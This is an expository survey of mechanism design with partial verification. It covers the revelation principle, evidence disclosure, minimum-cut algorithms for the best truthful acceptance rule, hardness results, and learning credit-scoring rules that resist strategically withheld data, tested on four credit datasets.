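Type 1 can pass for type 2, and type 2 for type 3, but type 1 can't pass for type 3. If the decision maker accepts only systems with a measured grade of 3, she gets exactly what she wants. Developers of grade 2 systems use the favourable settings and qualify, while developers of grade 1 systems can reach a measured grade of 2 at most. Her payoff is 6 + 2 = 8.

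No truthful rule can match this. A truthful rule that accepts grade 3 must also accept grade 2, which can imitate grade 3, and therefore grade 1, which can imitate grade 2. Her best truthful rule is to accept everybody, for a payoff of 4. Zhang and colleagues use the same three-type chain to explain why the principle needs transitivity.

The better rule sets the bar one grade above the standard the evaluator cares about. This resembles the emissions test in Perez-Richet and Skreta, where manufacturers of adequate cars cheat to meet an inflated standard. An unpleasant side effect is that the rule rejects a developer that tests its grade 2 system under ordinary settings and reports the result honestly.

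How much this matters depends on how many developers are honest. Let h be the share of developers, the same in every grade, who never use the favourable settings. With the bar at 3, the decision maker rejects grade 2 systems from honest developers and gets 8 − 6h. With the bar at 2, she accepts every grade 2 and grade 3 system, plus the grade 1 systems whose developers exaggerate, and gets 4 + 4h. The higher bar is better only if fewer than 40% of developers are honest. Above that share, she loses more by rejecting honest developers' grade 2 systems than she gains by keeping out exaggerated grade 1 systems.

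A limited ability to hide failed tests creates the same chain. Suppose an auditor would notice two missing results but not one. A developer with two fails can pass for one with a single fail, and a developer with one fail can pass for one with none, but a developer with two fails can't produce a clean record. A regulator who is willing to tolerate one fail should then demand a clean record. Developers with one fail will hide it and be accepted, so she wrongly rejects only those that disclose it. If developers can hide as many results as they like, those with two fails can also produce a clean record, and the rule stops working.

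A transitive relation makes the rule easier to find, but it doesn't necessarily make the decision better. The relation in the grading example would be transitive if favourable settings could raise a grade by two, and the decision maker could then get at most 4. It would also be transitive if she fixed the settings herself, since nobody could then imitate anybody else, but a truthful rule would get her 8. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, says the failure of the revelation principle is unfortunate only for analysis and computation, since an untruthful rule often does better than any truthful one.

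### When imitation is possible at a price

A developer can often exaggerate more by spending more. In Kephart's example, a seller offers a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. The buyer wants to accept fresh and decent crates, and acceptance is worth 20 to the seller. With dyes and scents, the seller can make a decent crate look fresh for 10, a rotten crate look decent for 10, or a rotten crate look fresh for 30.

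Acceptance is worth 20 to a seller. If the buyer accepts every crate that looks at least decent, a seller with a rotten crate can spend 10 on dye to make it look decent and still make 10. If she accepts only crates that look fresh, a seller with a decent crate can spend 10 on dye and make 10, but a seller with a rotten crate would have to spend 30, which is more than acceptance is worth. The stricter rule therefore gives her the right decision every time, but it makes sellers with decent crates buy a lot of otherwise unnecessary dye. At these prices, sellers can profitably make a crate look one grade better but not two, which is the same chain as in the grading example.

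Kephart derives exact conditions for the principle to hold with such costs. If the decision maker can't use payments, the condition is very demanding. Whenever type b can pass for type x at any finite cost, passing for x must cost type a no more than passing for b. For the crates, making rotten produce look fresh would have to cost no more than making it look decent. So in the acceptance problem, if a big exaggeration costs more than each of the two small ones that make it up, honest reporting leaves the decision maker worse off at some value of acceptance. For the crates, this happens at any value between 10 and 30.

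The condition is weaker if the buyer can adjust the price. For example, the buyer could accept decent-looking crates but pay 10 less for them. A seller with a decent crate would then make 10 without dye, as much as he made by dyeing it, and a seller who made a rotten crate look decent would only break even. Honest reporting works again, but only because sellers tell the truth when they are indifferent, as both are here. If the decision maker can adjust payments but must leave each type as well off as before, Kephart's condition is the triangle inequality, under which imitating x directly never costs more than imitating b and then going from b to x.

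When imitation is either free or impossible, payments help even more. According to Kephart, Yu (2011) showed that the principle then needs a strong form of transitivity only within groups of types that can all reach one another through chains of imitation. In the grading example, no chain leads back from grade 2 to grade 1, so the decision maker could use a truthful rule if she paid the full value of acceptance to every developer that reports a grade 1 system. Few regulators would want to reward developers for bad systems, and the payments would encourage people to build more of them. The condition is also easy to get wrong. In *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle”*, Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) acknowledge that Yu found a mistake in the condition they had proposed for the case with payments.

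### Room for only one result

A developer that is free to hide evidence may still be unable to show all of it, for example because a hearing lasts only an hour or a form has space for one result. The decision maker then can't ask for the complete file, and it is no longer obvious what an honest report would be.

Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, call an evidence structure normal if every type has one report, its maximal evidence, that distinguishes it as well as all its possible reports together. That is, any other type that can make this report can also make every other report available to the first type. Lipman and Seppi (1995) had introduced an essentially equivalent condition, called full reports. A developer that can hand over any combination of its documents always meets the normality condition, because its maximal evidence is the complete file. Bull and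 Watson prove that under normality the decision maker can ask every type for its maximal evidence, whatever she wants to achieve.

Now suppose that developers in the five-type example may show at most one result, so they can report a pass, a fail or nothing. PP can no longer prove that it has two passes, so it looks the same as P.

| Reports she accepts | Groups accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|
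| a pass | PP, P, PF | +3 |
| none | none | 0 |
| a pass or a fail | PP, P, PF, F | −2 |
| anything, including nothing | all five | −4 |
| a fail | PF, F | −12 |

The best value drops from 4 to 3 because the rule that earned 4 depended on seeing two passes at once.

The limit also leaves PF without maximal evidence. Showing only its pass makes it indistinguishable from P, which has no fail, and showing only its fail makes it indistinguishable from F, which has no pass. Bull and Watson use the same pattern, with two documents and a person who can present only one of them, to show that evidence then has no fixed meaning. A buyer who wants P and PF but not F needs PF to show its pass. A repair programme that takes only systems with a known fault wants PF and F but not P, so it needs PF to show its fail.

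A regulator would do worse if she required every developer with a failed test to use its only slot for the fail, even though this might seem more honest. PF will comply only if a fail is at least as good for it as a pass, so she would have to accept fails whenever she accepts passes. That lets in F and lowers her payoff to −2. Her best option under this requirement is to reject everyone and get 0, whereas she could get 3 by letting developers choose what to show.

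The developer of a grade 2 system has the same difficulty. The system's measured 2 could have come from a grade 1 system, and its measured 3 from a grade 3 system. Submitting the results from both settings would identify it, because a grade 1 system never measures 3 and a grade 3 system never measures 2. The decision maker could then ask for both results, accept every file that contains a 3, and get the full 8 with a truthful rule. Developers of grade 2 systems would no longer have to pass off a favourable result as an ordinary one. Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, prove an extended revelation principle for all cases in which people can send any combination of the messages available to them. Asking for the results under every setting is therefore a good alternative to raising the threshold for acceptance when a regulator suspects that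 developers choose flattering settings.

How often developers can show everything is debatable. Bull and Watson think normality is common in practice, but they cite Lipman and Seppi's suggestion that time limits, as in a debate, restrict how much a person can prove. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) assume normality for their main result in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, but call it an idealisation that leaves out time and other constraints. The assumption seems reasonable for a short test file but not for a developer with thousands of records. It failed in the earlier example with three results and two slots, where a developer with 1, 1 and 2 had to leave out its best result.

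When a developer can show only limited evidence, the decision maker may do better with a conversation than with a single report. Deneckere and Severinov show that she can let the developer make a claim first and then request particular evidence, provided she can impose a bad enough outcome on anyone who fails to produce it. In the acceptance problem, that outcome is rejection. Suppose the two tests in the five-type example are called A and B. A developer that claims to have passed both must show a pass on one of them, which the decision maker chooses by tossing a coin. PP can always comply. P and PF have one pass each, so they can comply half the time, and F and N never can. Her expected payoff is 4 + 3 − 3.5 = 3.5, which recovers half of what she lost when developers could show only one result. Deneckere and Severinov also find that when no outcome is bad enough to serve as a punishment,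 gradual disclosure can achieve more than a single exchange, and they see this as a foundation for a theory of debate.

One version of the revelation principle holds despite all these difficulties. Bull and Watson prove that the decision maker can always ask developers to state their true type alongside whatever evidence they submit. In the grading example, a developer would say that its system is a 2 and attach the measured 3, and she would accept it because a grade 1 system could not have produced that measurement. But as Kephart points out, this is of little help in designing a rule, because it doesn't tell her which evidence each type should submit. Finding that out is NP-hard in general.

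## Computing the best rule as a minimum cut

With five types of developer, we could find the best rule by listing the nine combinations of groups that the decision maker can accept. Fifty types can have up to 2^50 combinations, which is more than a quadrillion and too many to list. In their 2021 paper on partial verification, Zhang and colleagues avoid listing them by representing the problem as a network. The network's minimum cut gives the best truthful rule, which is also the best rule of any kind when the imitation relation is transitive.

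### A network for the five types

A network consists of points joined by one-way links, and each link has a capacity, the most flow it can carry. A cut is a set of links whose removal stops all flow from one point, the source, to another, the sink. Its capacity is the total capacity of those links.

For the accept-or-reject problem, the network has a source, a sink and a point for each type. The decision maker accepts the types that the source can still reach after the cut and rejects the others.

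| Link | Capacity | Meaning of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| source to PP | 4 | she rejects PP |
| source to P | 6 | she rejects P |
| PF to sink | 7 | she accepts PF |
| F to sink | 5 | she accepts F |
| N to sink | 2 | she accepts N |
| each type to every type that can imitate it | unlimited | not possible |

Because of the unbreakable links, the source can reach PF whenever it can reach P. This encodes the constraint that she can't accept a single pass without also accepting developers who hide a fail.

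Water can reach the sink by only one route, from the source to P, then to PF, then to the sink. PP is a dead end because no other type can produce two passes. The route has two breakable links, with capacities of 6 and 7, so the minimum cut removes the smaller one, from the source to P. The source can then reach only PP, so the best rule accepts only developers who show two passes. The cut has a capacity of 6, which gives the rule a value of 10 − 6 = 4, the same value we found earlier by listing every combination.

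The maximum flow is also 6, since the link from the source to P can carry no more. In every network, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut, so an algorithm can find the cut by computing the flow.

We saw earlier that accepting any pass becomes the best rule if PF does damage of 5 instead of 7. In the network, PF's link to the sink then has the smallest capacity on the route, so the minimum cut removes that link and the source can still reach PP, P and PF. The best rule switches at a damage of 6, where both rules are worth 4.

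### What the flow means

Each unit of flow pairs a unit of value from a good type with a unit of damage from a bad type that can imitate it. As with P and PF, the error probabilities for two such types sum to at least one, so the decision maker must lose at least one unit from every pair. A flow of 6 therefore proves that no rule, even one that uses lotteries, can lose less than 6. The cut describes a rule that loses exactly 6. Anyone can check the flow and the cut with simple arithmetic, without repeating the search.

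She can also use the flow to decide where better verification would help. All six units go from P to PF, so a register that stopped developers from hiding PF's failed test would be worth 6 to her, while stopping them from presenting F as N would be worth nothing.

Since about 1970, operations researchers have known this kind of problem as the maximum-closure or project-selection problem. The standard example is an open-pit mine, where a company can dig out a block of ore only after removing the rock above it. Accepting P is like digging for ore worth 6 under rock that costs 7 to remove.

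Two good types can share an imitator, just as two blocks of ore under the same rock can share the cost of removing it. Suppose PF could also pass for another good type, worth 3. Neither P nor the new type alone is worth enough to justify the damage of 7 from accepting PF, but together they are worth 9, so the decision maker should accept both. If she considered them one at a time, she would reject both.

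### Restricted approval and other outcomes in between

Regulators can often grant restricted approval, such as approval for limited use, instead of rejecting a system or approving it fully. Suppose all developers prefer full approval to restricted approval, and restricted approval to rejection. The table gives the decision maker's loss for each type, relative to the outcome she would choose if she could see that type's file.

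| Type | Rejection | Restricted approval | Full approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| P | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| PF | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| N | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 handles any number of ranked outcomes by giving each type a chain of links instead of a single point.

1. For each type, draw a chain from the source to the sink with one breakable link per outcome, ordered from the developer's least preferred outcome to its favourite. The capacity of each link is the decision maker's loss if that type gets that outcome.
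2. Wherever type A can pass for type B, add unbreakable links from every point on B's chain to the point at the same level on A's chain.
3. Find the minimum cut. Each type gets the outcome whose link the cut removes from its chain.

In the example, the cut removes the full-approval link from PP's chain, the restricted-approval links from the chains of P and PF, and the rejection links from the chains of F and N. The total loss is 0 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3, so the decision maker gets 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 4. A file with two passes earns full approval, and any other file with a pass earns restricted approval.

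The links between chains make the rule truthful. If the source can reach level 2 of B's chain, it can also reach level 2 of A's, so A's outcome is at least as good as B's and A has no reason to imitate B. Conversely, every truthful rule gives a cut of finite capacity, which removes the link for each type's outcome from that type's chain.

A cut that removes two links from the same chain doesn't correspond to a rule, because it assigns two outcomes to one type. Zhang and colleagues show that if a minimum cut does this, we can put back all but the last removed link in each chain without increasing the cut's total weight or having to break an unbreakable link. The finite-weight cuts that remove one link per chain therefore correspond one to one to truthful rules, and the one with the lowest weight gives the best rule.

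The network can also include a fixed loss from imitation. If imitating B sets A back as much as a one-step drop in outcome, the links from B's chain lead to points one level lower on A's chain.

### How fast the computation is

With n types and m outcomes, the network has mn + 2 points and at most roughly mn² links. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, the best method for minimum cuts took time proportional to n^2.5 × m^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors. The usual alternative was linear programming, which finds the best solution to a set of linear conditions. It took time proportional to n^2.37 × m^2.37 + n^4.74. With few outcomes, increasing the number of types tenfold would multiply the running time by about 300 for the cut and about 55,000 for the linear program.

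Flow algorithms have since become faster, at least in theory. In *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022) showed that a maximum flow can be computed in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of links. Ten times as many types would then take a little more than a hundred times as long. In *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles from Distance Oracles*, Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues (2026) simplified the method and made it faster for networks that gain links one at a time. Their version could suit a decision maker who keeps discovering new ways for developers to imitate each other.

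These results are of little practical use yet for networks of ordinary size. Kyng and colleagues guarantee a running time equal to the number of links multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any power of that number. But for a million links, the factor is about e^32, or 80 trillion, if we set its unspecified constant to 1. Zhang and colleagues make a more practical case for minimum cuts, pointing out that existing software solves them much faster than linear programs.

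### Lotteries with three or more outcomes

A decision maker who minimises her expected loss never needs to randomise when she can only accept or reject. She may need to when she can also grant restricted approval, because a developer can value an even chance of full approval or rejection just as much, and that lottery can give her a lower expected loss.

Suppose developers value restricted approval half as much as full approval. Suppose also that PF needs so much supervision under restricted approval that the decision maker loses 5 instead of 1. Without lotteries, her best rule is again to approve only PP, for a loss of 6. With a lottery, she can reduce her expected loss to 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 by giving P restricted approval and tossing a coin to decide whether to fully approve or reject PF.

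PF gains nothing by hiding its fail, because restricted approval is worth the same to it as the coin toss. If it hid the fail anyway, her loss would rise to 7. She could make showing the fail strictly better for PF by giving it a slightly better than even chance of approval, which would raise her loss slightly.

Zhang and colleagues show with an example that the advantage of lotteries has no upper limit. Two types can each pass for the other, and three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to both. With the first type, the middle outcome causes the decision maker no loss, but either of the others is a disaster. With the second type, only the middle outcome is a disaster. The second type could be a traffic system that works if every car uses it and does no harm if none does, but causes accidents if only some do. A truthful rule without lotteries must give both types the same outcome, which will be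 a disaster with one of them. With lotteries, the decision maker can give the first type the middle outcome and toss a coin between the other two for the second. Both types then expect a value of 2, so neither gains by passing for the other, and the decision maker loses nothing.

Lotteries don't help if the decision maker's losses are convex in the developers' utility, meaning that replacing an outcome with a lottery the developer values equally never reduces the decision maker's loss. The original table for restricted approval meets this condition. For example, the decision maker loses 2 on P under restricted approval and an average of 3 under a coin toss between the extremes.

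The proof starts from any truthful rule with lotteries. Convexity allows the decision maker to narrow each type's lottery to two neighbouring outcomes without changing what the developer expects or increasing her own loss. As with accept-or-reject rules, she then draws one number between 0 and 1 for all types together, and each type gets the better of its two outcomes if the number is no higher than that type's probability of getting it. Every rule this produces is truthful, and at least one does as well as the original rule.

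When losses are not convex, Algorithm 2 of Zhang and colleagues replaces them with their convex envelope. For each type and outcome, it computes the smallest expected loss from any lottery that the developer values as much as that outcome. In the supervision example, this changes PF's losses from 0, 5 and 7 to 0, 3.5 and 7. The algorithm then finds the minimum cut with the new losses and turns each outcome back into the lottery that achieves its loss. The extra steps take very little time, and a lottery over at most two outcomes is enough for each type.

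Many institutions can't openly use lotteries to make decisions, as Zhang and colleagues remark about college admissions. Algorithm 1 finds the best truthful rule that uses no lotteries, whether or not the losses are convex, while the linear program generally does not.

### Costs that several types share

So far, the decision maker's total loss has been the sum of her losses on the individual types. This is no longer true if accepting anyone at all requires her to set up an inspection office.

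To include such an overhead in the accept-or-reject network, she adds a point for the office, links it to the sink with a capacity equal to the office's cost, and draws unbreakable links to it from every type. In the original five-type example, an office that costs 3 reduces her best value from 4 to 1. If it costs 5, the flow rises to 10 and her best choice is to reject everyone.

Zhang and colleagues cover a broader class of losses, called submodular. Let c(A) be the total loss from accepting the set of types A. The loss is submodular if, for any two sets A and B,

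c(A) + c(B) ≥ c(A ∪ B) + c(A ∩ B).

An overhead satisfies this condition because two sets of types can share one office. If one truthful rule accepts set A and another accepts set B, other truthful rules can accept their union and their intersection. Existing algorithms for submodular functions can therefore find the best truthful rule in polynomial time, though much more slowly than a minimum cut. With only two outcomes, she again doesn't need a lottery.

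Some structure of this kind is essential, because if one unknown combination of outcomes has a loss of 0 and every other combination has a loss of 1, the decision maker can only guess.

Zhang and colleagues mention another application, limits on the number of students a university can admit. But a strict limit violates the condition, because two groups that each fit under it may exceed it together. So a decision maker with a fixed number of places can't include the limit in her losses and rely on these algorithms.

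### Problems that no known algorithm solves quickly

A minimum cut finds the best truthful rule, but an untruthful rule can earn more. In the earlier grading example, the best truthful rule accepts everyone and earns 4, while an untruthful rule earns 8.

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule of any kind is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, even if the decision maker can only accept or reject. Their proof uses MinSAT, a puzzle with several statements and a list of clauses such as "A is true or B is false". The task is to label each statement true or false so that as few clauses as possible hold.

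To turn the puzzle into an acceptance problem, imagine that each developer can show one document at a time.

- For every statement there is a good developer with two documents, one marked "true" and one marked "false".
- For every clause there is a bad developer that holds copies of the documents the clause mentions.
- Rejecting a single good developer costs more than accepting all the bad ones.

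The decision maker therefore has to accept at least one document from every good developer, and any bad developer with a copy of an accepted document is also accepted. Keeping out as many bad developers as possible is the same as solving the puzzle, which is NP-hard.

Approximating the best rule doesn't help in the worst case. A decision maker who accepts everyone or rejects everyone, whichever is right more often, makes the correct decision at least half the time. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) proves that guaranteeing substantially more than half of what the best rule achieves is NP-hard. So even if some rule gets almost every case right, a fast algorithm may find nothing much better than accepting or rejecting everyone.

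Many practical problems are easier than the worst case. If every developer has at most two possible reports, Hoefer and colleagues can quickly find a rule that gets at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the best result. They also describe a condition from earlier work by Sher, called foresight, that makes the best rule easy to compute. It requires every good type to have a report that is hardest for bad types to copy, meaning that any bad type that can make it can also make all of the good type's other reports.

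Foresight is weaker than Bull and Watson's normality condition, which also requires bad types to have such a report. The five-type example with room for only one result satisfies foresight but not normality. It satisfies foresight because PP and P can each show a pass or nothing, and so can PF, the only bad type that can show a pass. PF has no single report that identifies it, but this doesn't matter here because the decision maker does not want to accept PF. In the network for this case, PP and P both lead to PF, the minimum cut has capacity 7, and the decision maker's best value is 10 − 7 = 3, as we found earlier.

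The problem can also be hard when the revelation principle holds, if developers disagree about which outcomes are better. One developer might want full approval, while another prefers restricted approval because it worries about liability. The layered network can't represent this disagreement, because it ranks the outcomes in the same order for every type. Zhang and colleagues show that finding the best truthful rule without lotteries is then NP-hard, even with only three outcomes. It remains NP-hard even if the outcomes can be arranged in a line so that each type has a favourite and likes the others less the farther they are from it. If the decision maker can use lotteries, a linear program still finds the best truthful rule in polynomial time.

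### Too many types

Even a fast algorithm is of little use if the network is too large to write down. If there are k tests, and a developer may hold a pass, a fail or no result for each, there are 3^k types. Ten tests give 59,049 types, which a computer can handle, but twenty give about 3.5 billion.

The decision maker can draw fewer links by including only those for hiding a single result, since a developer can hide several results one at a time. For ten tests, this leaves about 394,000 unbreakable links. But the number of types stays the same, and she also needs to estimate the value of accepting each type, which for most types she would have to learn from data.

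She can use far fewer types if only the numbers of passes and fails matter. With up to fifty results, there are just 1,326 possible pairs of counts. This works if the tests are equally informative, but not if a fail on one test is much worse than a fail on another.

### Testing what a consultant knows

When the amount of evidence varies continuously, there are infinitely many types, but the best rule may still be simple. Dasgupta and Xia (2025), in *Screening Knowledge with Verifiable Evidence*, find a simple best rule for pass-or-fail tests of knowledge. In their example, a firm decides whether to keep a consultant who has advised it on an investment. The consultant collects evidence for and against investing, and he can hide evidence but not invent it. The firm later learns whether investing was right and can use this in its decision.

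Firms value both extensive evidence and accurate judgement. A consultant who hides the findings that contradict his advice seems more certain but shows less evidence. Suppose a good consultant finds something in 60% of his enquiries and a bad one in 50%, and that 90% of the good one's findings point in the right direction, against 70% of the bad one's. In any one enquiry, the good consultant is then 0.4 times as likely as the bad one to get a misleading finding, and 0.8 times as likely to find nothing. The consultant doesn't know which findings are misleading, but those in the minority probably are, so he has a reason to hide them.

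If the good consultant found something in 90% of his enquiries, these ratios would be 0.6 and 0.2. Even a misleading finding would then be better for the consultant than none, so he would willingly show everything. In general, Dasgupta and Xia show that the firm loses nothing from full disclosure when good and bad consultants differ more in how much they find than in how accurate their findings are.

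When accuracy matters more, the firm's best test is to ask for a prediction and keep the consultant only if he turns out to be right and has shown a minimum amount of evidence for his answer. Many exams similarly give credit for a correct answer only if the student justifies it. The firm only has to choose the minimum. However, this result assumes that the two possible answers are symmetric and that no evidence is so good that the firm would keep the consultant even if he were wrong.

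A later summary by Dasgupta and Xia describes a more general test. The firm keeps a consultant who shows a lot of evidence and dismisses one who shows very little, whether or not they are right, and it uses the prediction to decide the cases in between. If the firm is only moderately sensitive to quality, its best test uses only the prediction.

Algorithm 1 could not have found these tests, even with a finite number of types, because consultants with different evidence rank the outcomes differently. A consultant whose evidence mostly favours investing would rather be judged on the prediction that investing is right, while one with the opposite evidence would prefer the opposite prediction.

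The proof nevertheless resembles the flow argument. Dasgupta and Xia construct a transport plan, which moves value from types the firm wants to pass to types that can imitate them by hiding evidence. For example, two consultants might have equal evidence for investing, but one has more evidence against it. If investing proves right, the firm gains from passing the consultant with less contrary evidence and loses from passing the other, who can hide the extra evidence. Apart from an adjustment for their different beliefs, a gain of 6 outweighs a loss of 5, so the firm should pass both. If the loss is 7, the firm should raise the minimum until both fail.

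## Loan applicants who leave fields blank: learning a rule from data

To build the network for a minimum cut, the decision maker needs to know the value of accepting each type. A lender rarely knows these values, but it has records of which past borrowers repaid. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies how to learn an acceptance rule from these records when future applicants may leave fields blank. The applicants are in the developer's position because they can hide a bad credit history but can't invent a good one.

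Some loan applicants leave the credit history field blank because they have no credit history, and others do it to hide a bad one. The lender can't tell them apart, so rejecting every incomplete form would also reject honest applicants. American colleges face the same problem with the SAT and the ACT, because applicants need only one of these two admission tests. A student who took both and reports only the better score looks just like a student who took one.

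### Why filling in the blanks invites more of them

Suppose a lender has records of 75 past borrowers, all with high incomes.

| Credit history | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| good | 30 | 5 |
| none | 12 | 4 |
| bad | 6 | 18 |

Many learning methods need a value in every field, so analysts usually fill a blank with the average or the most common value. The most common history here is a good one, so the lender would treat a blank as a good history and reject only applicants who report a bad one. On the past records, this rule makes 5 + 4 + 6 = 15 errors.

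Once the rule is in use, applicants with bad histories will leave the field blank. If applicants are otherwise like the past borrowers, the lender accepts everyone and makes 27 errors in 75 decisions. Accepting only applicants who show a good history would reduce this to 5 + 12 + 6 = 23 errors. No rule that accepts blanks can make fewer errors, because it would also accept the applicants with bad histories.

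Another common method, reduced-feature modelling, trains a separate rule for each combination of completed fields instead of filling in the blanks. An applicant who can complete ten fields can then choose among 1,024 rules by deciding which fields to leave blank, and an unqualified applicant can be accepted if even one of those rules is too lenient.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, show this with a three-type chain like the one in the earlier grading example. Half the population is of type 1 and should be rejected, and the other half is of type 2 and should be accepted. A rule that rejects type 1 and accepts type 2 fits any number of past cases perfectly. But once the rule is in use, type 1 reports as type 2, so half of all decisions are wrong. They propose that the lender count each rule's errors as if every past applicant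 had made the best report available under that rule. In the lending example, this raises the count for the fill-in rule from 15 to 27.

### What every truthful rule looks like

Applicants who can hide any field have a transitive imitation relation, so the lender can limit its search to truthful rules. Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that every truthful rule in this setting is a list of sufficient conditions. Each condition looks at certain fields and fails if any of them is blank. The lender accepts anyone who meets at least one condition. For example, it might accept applicants with

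- an income of at least 60,000, or
- an income of at least 30,000 and a good credit history.

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a bad history meets neither condition, and hiding the history doesn't help. An applicant with 70,000 and a bad history meets the first condition whether or not he shows his history.

Such lists are truthful because filling in another field can't make an applicant fail a condition she already meets. Every truthful rule can also be written as such a list. The condition for each set of fields is that the rule accepts their values when no other fields are completed. Anyone the rule accepts meets the condition for the fields she completed. And if an applicant meets any of the conditions, she could have hidden her other fields and been accepted, so a truthful rule must accept her complete file too.

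A bad credit history can therefore never turn an acceptance into a rejection. If the lender wants to turn away people with 70,000 and a bad history, it must also turn away people with 70,000 and no history. The same is true in the paper's admissions example. The college wants to accept students with a high SAT score and students who took only the ACT and did well, but not students with a low SAT score and a high ACT score. Because this last group can leave out the SAT, the best rule accepts only students who show a high SAT score, which excludes everyone who took only the ACT.

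### Three ways to learn a truthful rule

MINCUT, the first of the paper's three methods, applies the minimum cut from the previous section to the past records. In the lending example, the cut gives the rule with 23 errors. The unbreakable links make the rule truthful, and no truthful rule makes fewer errors on the past records. The network needs only one point per record, so computing time depends on the number of past borrowers, not the number of possible files.

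MINCUT generalizes poorly to files it has not seen. It accepts a new applicant only if she could submit the same file as a past borrower whom the rule accepts. If the records give incomes to the cent, almost nobody can, so the lender rejects nearly everyone. Sorting incomes into a few bins makes matches more likely.

Zhang and Conitzer make this weakness precise. If the lender considers every truthful rule, the number of past cases it needs is proportional to

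(D + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where ε is the extra error it will tolerate, δ is the probability of exceeding it, and D is the size of the largest group of types in which nobody can pass for anybody else, even through a chain of imitations. In the earlier five-type example D is 2, because PP and PF can't imitate each other but any third type would be linked to one of them. With ten yes-or-no fields, D is at least 15,360, the number of files with exactly seven fields completed. With two exact amounts, such as income and savings, D is infinite, and no number of records guarantees a good rule.

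The second method, hill-climbing or HC, works directly with the list of conditions.

1. The lender chooses some sets of fields and a simple kind of classifier, such as logistic regression, to serve as the condition for each set.
2. It takes one condition and finds the past cases that all the other conditions reject.
3. It retrains the condition to make as few errors as possible on those cases.
4. It does the same for the other conditions and repeats the round until the total number of errors stops falling.

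The resulting rule is truthful because it is a list of conditions. If each retraining finds the best classifier of its kind, every round but the last removes at least one error, so the procedure must end. In the experiments, it usually took no more than five rounds.

However, the procedure may not end at the best rule. Suppose condition A uses only income and condition B uses income and history. If B starts by accepting borrowers with good histories, A is left with the 40 who have a bad history or none. Only 18 of them repaid, so A rejects them, and the lender gets the best rule, with 23 errors. If B starts by rejecting everyone, A accepts all 75, because 48 of them repaid. B then has no cases to learn from, and the procedure can stop there with 27 errors.

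HC is less prone than MINCUT to memorising the records, provided that the list is short. With n conditions and m past cases, the error rate on future applicants exceeds the rate on past ones by at most an amount of order

√((dn · log(dn) · log m + log(1/δ))/m),

with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension of the simple classifiers, the largest number of cases that they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. For linear classifiers, it is one more than the number of fields. The trouble is that k fields have 2^k subsets. Four fields give only 16, but the 23 fields in one of the paper's data sets give more than eight million, so the lender must choose which ones to use.

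The third method, incentive-compatible logistic regression or IC-LR, can use all the fields at once. Ordinary logistic regression multiplies each field by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and accepts applicants whose total is at least zero. IC-LR codes every field so that its values are never negative and a blank counts as zero. Whenever a training step makes a weight negative, the method resets the weight to zero. Completing a field can then never lower the total, so nobody gains from a blank. (The paper's pseudocode also stops the constant from going negative. This must be a slip, because the total could then never fall below zero and the lender would accept everyone.)

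IC-LR takes about as long to train as ordinary logistic regression. It also needs no more past cases, since restricting a family of rules to its truthful members never increases its VC dimension, as Zhang and Conitzer prove. But IC-LR has to ignore any field in which a high value is a bad sign, such as debt. The lender can fix this by adding an inverted copy of the field. If the largest possible debt is 100,000, a debt of 20,000 becomes 80,000, and a blank counts the same as the maximum debt. The lender can instead divide the field into bins, which also works when both very high and very low values are bad signs.

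### Tests on four credit data sets

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit datasets from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, with 690 to 30,000 cases and 15 to 64 fields each. They discarded cases at random until good and bad ones were equally common, so a rule that accepts everyone scores 50%. They blanked out a random share of all values to imitate people who really lack the information. Then they trained each method on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions with 20% of values missing and only the four most informative fields used. HC and both ordinary methods use logistic regression.

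| Method | Applicants | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in blanks | honest | 79.6 | 66.3 | 71.4 | 67.0 |
| Filling in blanks | strategic | 79.1 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Separate rule for each set of fields | honest | 80.8 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Separate rule for each set of fields | strategic | 54.5 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| HC | either | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
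| MINCUT | either | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| MINCUT with bins | either | 78.9 | 62.9 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
| IC-LR | either | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| IC-LR with bins | either | 80.0 | 65.1 | 69.8 | 64.6 |

Without bins, HC is the most consistent of the three methods. MINCUT does no better than chance on the Polish data, where all four fields are exact amounts, but bins largely fix this. IC-LR fails on the Taiwanese data, apparently because high values there are bad signs. Adding inverted copies of the fields raises its score from 49.9% to 67.1%.

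With honest applicants, filling in blanks is more accurate than HC on all four data sets, by 5.5 percentage points in Poland. A lender whose applicants don't withhold anything would therefore lose accuracy by using HC to guard against withholding. Even with strategic applicants, filling in blanks matches HC in Australia and Poland, because the values filled in there happen to count against the applicant, so people have little reason to leave a field blank.

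A lender shouldn't rely on this, because each extra field gives applicants another chance to hide something. With all 15 Australian fields, withholding reduced the accuracy of filling in blanks from 80.2% to 70.1%. With all 64 Polish fields, it fell from 72.9% to 50.7%, while IC-LR with bins scored 77.3%. MINCUT performs poorly with so many fields, and its accuracy stayed close to 50% on most of the data sets, even with bins.

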